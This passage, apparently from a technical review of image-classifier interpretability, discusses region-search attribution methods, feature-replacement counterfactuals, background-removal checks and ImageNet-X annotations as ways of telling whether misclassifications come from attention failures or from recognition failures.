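| Input gradients | 0.189 | 0.061 | 0.275 | 0.090 |
| RISE | 0.254 | 0.098 | 0.373 | 0.146 |
| PhaseWin | 0.426 | 0.219 | 0.631 | 0.387 |
| Full greedy search | 0.483 | 0.275 | 0.667 | 0.436 |

On CLIP RN101, PhaseWin kept 88% of the full search's score for the wrong class and 80% for the true class. For the wrong class, it ran the model about 1,010 times per picture, compared with about 1,750 for the full search. Every method scored lower on the true class, as expected, because the network had predicted another class.

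The test itself again favors the full search, which Gu and colleagues fairly describe as the strongest "raw optimizer" for insertion and deletion. A high score proves that a set of regions can produce the label, but not that the network relied on them when it classified the whole picture.

Still, the highest true-class probability found by the full search averaged 0.661 on ResNet-101, so in at least 32% of the errors some set of regions was enough for the right label. The average was 0.743 for the larger CLIP model (ViT-L/14) and 0.480 for CLIP RN101. The zoom experiments showed a similar pattern on ImageNet-R, where better framing corrected a much larger share of CLIP's errors than of ResNet-50's.

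### When a restored label points to an attention failure

If the network misclassifies a drawn lighthouse as "candle" but predicts "lighthouse" when LiMA leaves only the tower visible, it can recognize this lighthouse, and something else in the picture must have caused the error. If no set of regions produces "lighthouse", the error is probably a failure to recognize the lighthouse.

Restoring the correct label does not by itself establish an attention failure, because the misleading evidence may also lie on the object. Suppose the network labels a lighthouse "candle" when its lamp is visible but "lighthouse" when the lamp is hidden. The lamp caused the error, but it is part of the lighthouse, so this is a recognition failure. A researcher therefore has to check what the search left out, and searching for the wrong class can help. A "candle" set in the sky and a "lighthouse" set on the tower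 fit an attention failure, whereas two sets on the tower suggest that the network misread part of the object.

The set of regions that restores the correct label may also include background. In a clownfish photograph that LanguageBind classified correctly, showing the model only the regions that HSIC-Attribution had marked on the fish barely raised the score for the correct class. The score rose when the model saw LiMA's set, which included the fish and its surroundings. For a misclassified image, a set like that would show that the model could recognise the fish in its surroundings, but not that it could recognise the fish alone.

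A failed search is also ambiguous, because the size of the set can depend heavily on how the picture is divided. Chen and colleagues compared superpixels with Segment Anything on six example pictures. For a toaster, the set covered 5.5% of the picture with Segment Anything and 96.0% with superpixels. For a marmot, it covered 63.4% with Segment Anything and 12.4% with superpixels. A researcher who used only superpixels would have concluded that no compact region was enough for "toaster".

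The greedy search also does not guarantee the best set. For objectives where each added region helps less as the set grows, a greedy search provably finds a set close to the best possible. Gu and colleagues prove that the usual objective, which scores the effects of both showing and removing the set, lacks this property except in trivial cases. They prove other guarantees under further assumptions, which a network may not meet. A failed search is more convincing if it fails under several ways of dividing the picture.

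### Could the search produce any label?

The main objection to these searches is that they might find a set of regions for almost any class. There are about 92 billion ways to choose 12 of 49 regions, roughly a quarter of the picture. The search tries only a tiny fraction of these sets, but it moves towards the requested class at every step. Networks can also classify misleading inputs with high confidence, as when VGG-16 labelled an altered photograph of a dog and a cat "airliner".

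LiMA searches over whole regions, so it is more constrained than attacks that alter individual pixels. It can hide or show the tower, but can't make it look like an aircraft. How much this constraint helps depends on the number of regions. When Chen and colleagues increased the number from 49 to 121, ImageBind's highest true-class probability with up to a quarter of the picture visible rose from 0.535 to 0.617 on average. They interpret the rise as better attribution from finer regions, but we would also expect a rise if more regions gave the search more ways to reach its target.

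Running the same search for an unrelated third class, such as "goldfish", can separate these explanations. If the search can restore "lighthouse" but never produces "goldfish", the restored label probably reflects something the network detected in the tower. If it produces both equally easily, we learn little about the error. Chen and colleagues always search for the true class. The wrong class in the PhaseWin experiments cannot serve as this control because it was the network's original prediction.

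Suppose a search restores the true class in 60% of errors and reaches a random class in 5%. If the true class were also reachable by chance 5% of the time, the share of errors with real evidence for it would be about

$$\frac{0.60 - 0.05}{1 - 0.05} \approx 58\%$$

If the search reached the random class in 50% of errors, the same calculation would give only 20%. Even this control is too weak if the random class starts with a much lower score than the true one. A fairer test would also search for a wrong class that scores close to the true class on the full picture, and compare how much of the picture each search has to reveal.

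The ImageNet errors in both studies came from photographs, but the control matters even more for renditions. In a line drawing, many superpixels contain only blank paper. If the hidden pixels are black, a few visible pieces of white paper form a bright, sharp-edged shape that the network might recognise as an object. Repeating the search with white fill would show whether the label came from the drawing or from the shape of the visible region.

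### Changing features until the label is correct

*Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (Zhang, Yin and Lee, 2025) describes another approach, which changes the features the network has extracted from the picture. It was designed for similar classes, such as bird species and dog breeds, to find the detail that caused a mistake. A map of the whole animal doesn't show that detail.

The method works on the grid of features from the last convolutional layer. It weakens the features around each cell in turn and measures how much the prediction changes. It then replaces the features of the cell that contributes most with similar ones from a pool of 20 correctly classified pictures, choosing a replacement that raises the true class's score. It repeats this until the predicted label is correct or it has made 100 replacements.

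Let $h^{(0)}$ be the original features, $h^*$ the final ones, and $s^{(0)}$ and $s^*$ the contributions of the cells before and after the change. The method produces two maps:

$$M_{\text{inv}} = s^{(0)} \cdot \frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(h^{(0)} - h^*)}{\sum \mathrm{ReLU}(h^{(0)} - h^*)} \qquad M_{\text{dom}} = s^* \cdot \frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(h^* - h^{(0)})}{\sum \mathrm{ReLU}(h^* - h^{(0)})}$$

$M_{\text{inv}}$ marks features that had supported the wrong class and became weaker. Zhang and colleagues call them "invariant", which is confusing because these features changed. $M_{\text{dom}}$ marks features that support the correct class and became stronger. In one example, a network labelled a cactus wren as a roadrunner (genus *Geococcyx*). The map for the wrong class marked the head, and the map for the correct class marked the area around the feet.

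On the bird dataset, the maps had an insertion score of 43.0% for ResNet-50, compared with 36.4% for Grad-CAM. The deletion score (lower is better) was 10.3% in one of the paper's tables and 9.3% in another, compared with 18.6% for Grad-CAM. An explanation took 5.2 seconds on average, about a third as long as RISE.

Unlike LiMA, this method adds evidence from other pictures, so a corrected label doesn't show that the network could have recognised the object in the original. It is useful for identifying what was missing. If the replacements all fall on the bird, the error looks like a recognition failure, and the maps suggest which body part to examine. But the maps are less precise than they look, because each cell of the last layer can depend on a large part of the picture.

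### Checking a map by removing the background

A researcher can test a diagnosis more directly by removing the background and comparing the result with the map. For the cartoon lighthouse, the researcher would compute a map for "candle", replace everything except the tower with a plain fill, and run the network again. The tower should stay the same size and in the same place, since enlarging it could correct the error by itself.

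| | Removing the background fixes the error | Removing the background does not fix the error |
|---|---|---|
| **"Candle" map mostly off the tower** | Attention failure | Map in doubt, unless the "candle" score falls sharply |
| **"Candle" map mostly on the tower** | Map in doubt | Recognition failure |

Suppose the network gives "candle" a probability of 0.60 and "lighthouse" 0.15. If the map highlights the sky, and removing the sky lowers "candle" to 0.10 and raises "lighthouse" to 0.55, both results suggest an attention failure.

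If the map highlights the tower and the score for "candle" stays near 0.60 after the sky is removed, both results suggest a recognition failure. Showing the classifier only the sky would be a useful extra check, because the "candle" score should then fall.

If the map highlights the tower but replacing the sky with a plain fill fixes the error, the result is harder to explain. The map may have failed to show that the network used the sky. Or the map may be accurate but incomplete, because the sky might have lowered the "lighthouse" score without raising the "candle" score, and a "candle" map would not show that. A map of the difference between the two scores could show it. The plain fill might also have made the tower easier to recognise by giving it a sharper outline, which the researcher could test by trying several fills.

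When the map highlights the sky but removing the sky doesn't fix the error, the map was probably wrong if the "candle" score stays near 0.60. If the score instead falls to 0.10 and the network predicts "castle", the original error still counts as an attention failure, though better focus would not have corrected it.

Maps may often miss the object in errors that cropping does not correct. In Li and colleagues' ImageNet-A results, about 70% of maps missed the object, but cropping corrected only about 26% of errors. These figures imply that in at least roughly 44% of errors, the map missed the object and cropping failed to correct the prediction. This is only an estimate, because the two figures come from slightly different sets of photographs, but it is large enough that a map off the object should not be treated as a diagnosis without also checking the predicted class's score.

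Calling a map "mostly off the tower" also requires a sensible threshold, because about 42% of Grad-CAM's energy for ResNet-50 lies outside the object even on ordinary photographs. A researcher could set the threshold by computing maps for correctly classified renditions in the same style, and could remove the backgrounds from those pictures too. If the fill that replaced the backgrounds turned many correct answers into wrong ones, an image that stayed misclassified without its background would be weak evidence about whether the classifier recognizes the object.

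### Good attention and wrong answers in vision-language models

In *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks*, Mann, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested whether attention can predict which answers are correct in LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL, three models that answer questions about pictures. "Attention" here means the weights inside a transformer, so the results apply only indirectly to explanation maps. The models date from 2023 and 2024 and are much weaker than the best current ones.

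The team measured how scattered the attention was and how many clusters it formed. Across 3,090 samples, the correlation with a correct answer was 0.001 for the number of clusters (95% interval from −0.034 to 0.036) and −0.012 for scatter. In 15% of the wrong answers, the attention was concentrated on the relevant object. For example, PaliGemma focused tightly on one region in a picture of a dog with a red collar but answered that the dog wasn't wearing a collar. In 22% of the correct answers, the attention was scattered.

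When the model attended to the relevant object and still answered wrongly, the error resembles a recognition failure. Correct answers with scattered attention are less surprising, because some questions, such as whether it was a rainy day, concerned the whole scene and had no single relevant region. The measures of scatter and clustering don't record whether attention is on the right object, so their near-zero correlations don't show that the location of the evidence is irrelevant.

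Attention did affect the answers. Hiding the 30% of patches that received the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 points for LLaVA and 11.3 points for PaliGemma. A larger network trained on LLaVA's full attention patterns ranked a random right answer above a random wrong one 72.5% of the time (50% is chance). A similar predictor using the model's internal features reached 95.6% on a test of whether objects were present. Mann and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that tidy attention does not guarantee a correct answer, but not that attention maps contain no useful information.

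### What people marked as unusual

People can also describe what is unusual about the pictures that models get wrong. For *ImageNet-X* (Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022), annotators compared each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures with three typical pictures of the same class, which were those that ResNet-50 had classified correctly with the most confidence. They could tick any of 16 differences, including pose, background, texture, style and whether something blocked the object. Annotators also wrote a short description, which software used to choose the main difference.

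The team then compared each model's error rate on pictures with a given main difference with its overall error rate:

$$\text{error ratio} = \frac{1 - \text{accuracy on pictures with the difference}}{1 - \text{overall accuracy}}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the difference has no association with errors. For a vision transformer with 84% accuracy, the ratios for texture, blocked objects and unusual subcategories (such as a rare breed) were between 2.02 and 2.11, so its error rate on those pictures was about 32% to 34%, compared with 16% overall. The same three differences had the strongest association with errors across broad groups of models. Most models did comparatively well when the main difference was the background.

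This gives some support to the recognition view, because unusual textures and subcategories are properties of the object, but it doesn't rule out attention failures. A network can rely on the background even when the background is typical, and it may have little else to use when the object's texture is unusual. The annotators marked how each picture differed from typical ones, without seeing why a model had misclassified it. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues also found that models did worst on the differences where ImageNet's labels were least accurate, so some of the apparent weaknesses may be labelling errors.

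The annotations could offer an easy way to check explanation maps. Among misclassified photographs, maps should highlight areas outside the object more often when the image differs mainly in background than when it differs mainly in texture. If they don't, either the maps or the annotations are a poor guide to the causes of errors. The same check on ImageNet-R would need new annotations that compare each picture with typical renditions in its style, because almost every picture would differ in style from ordinary photographs.
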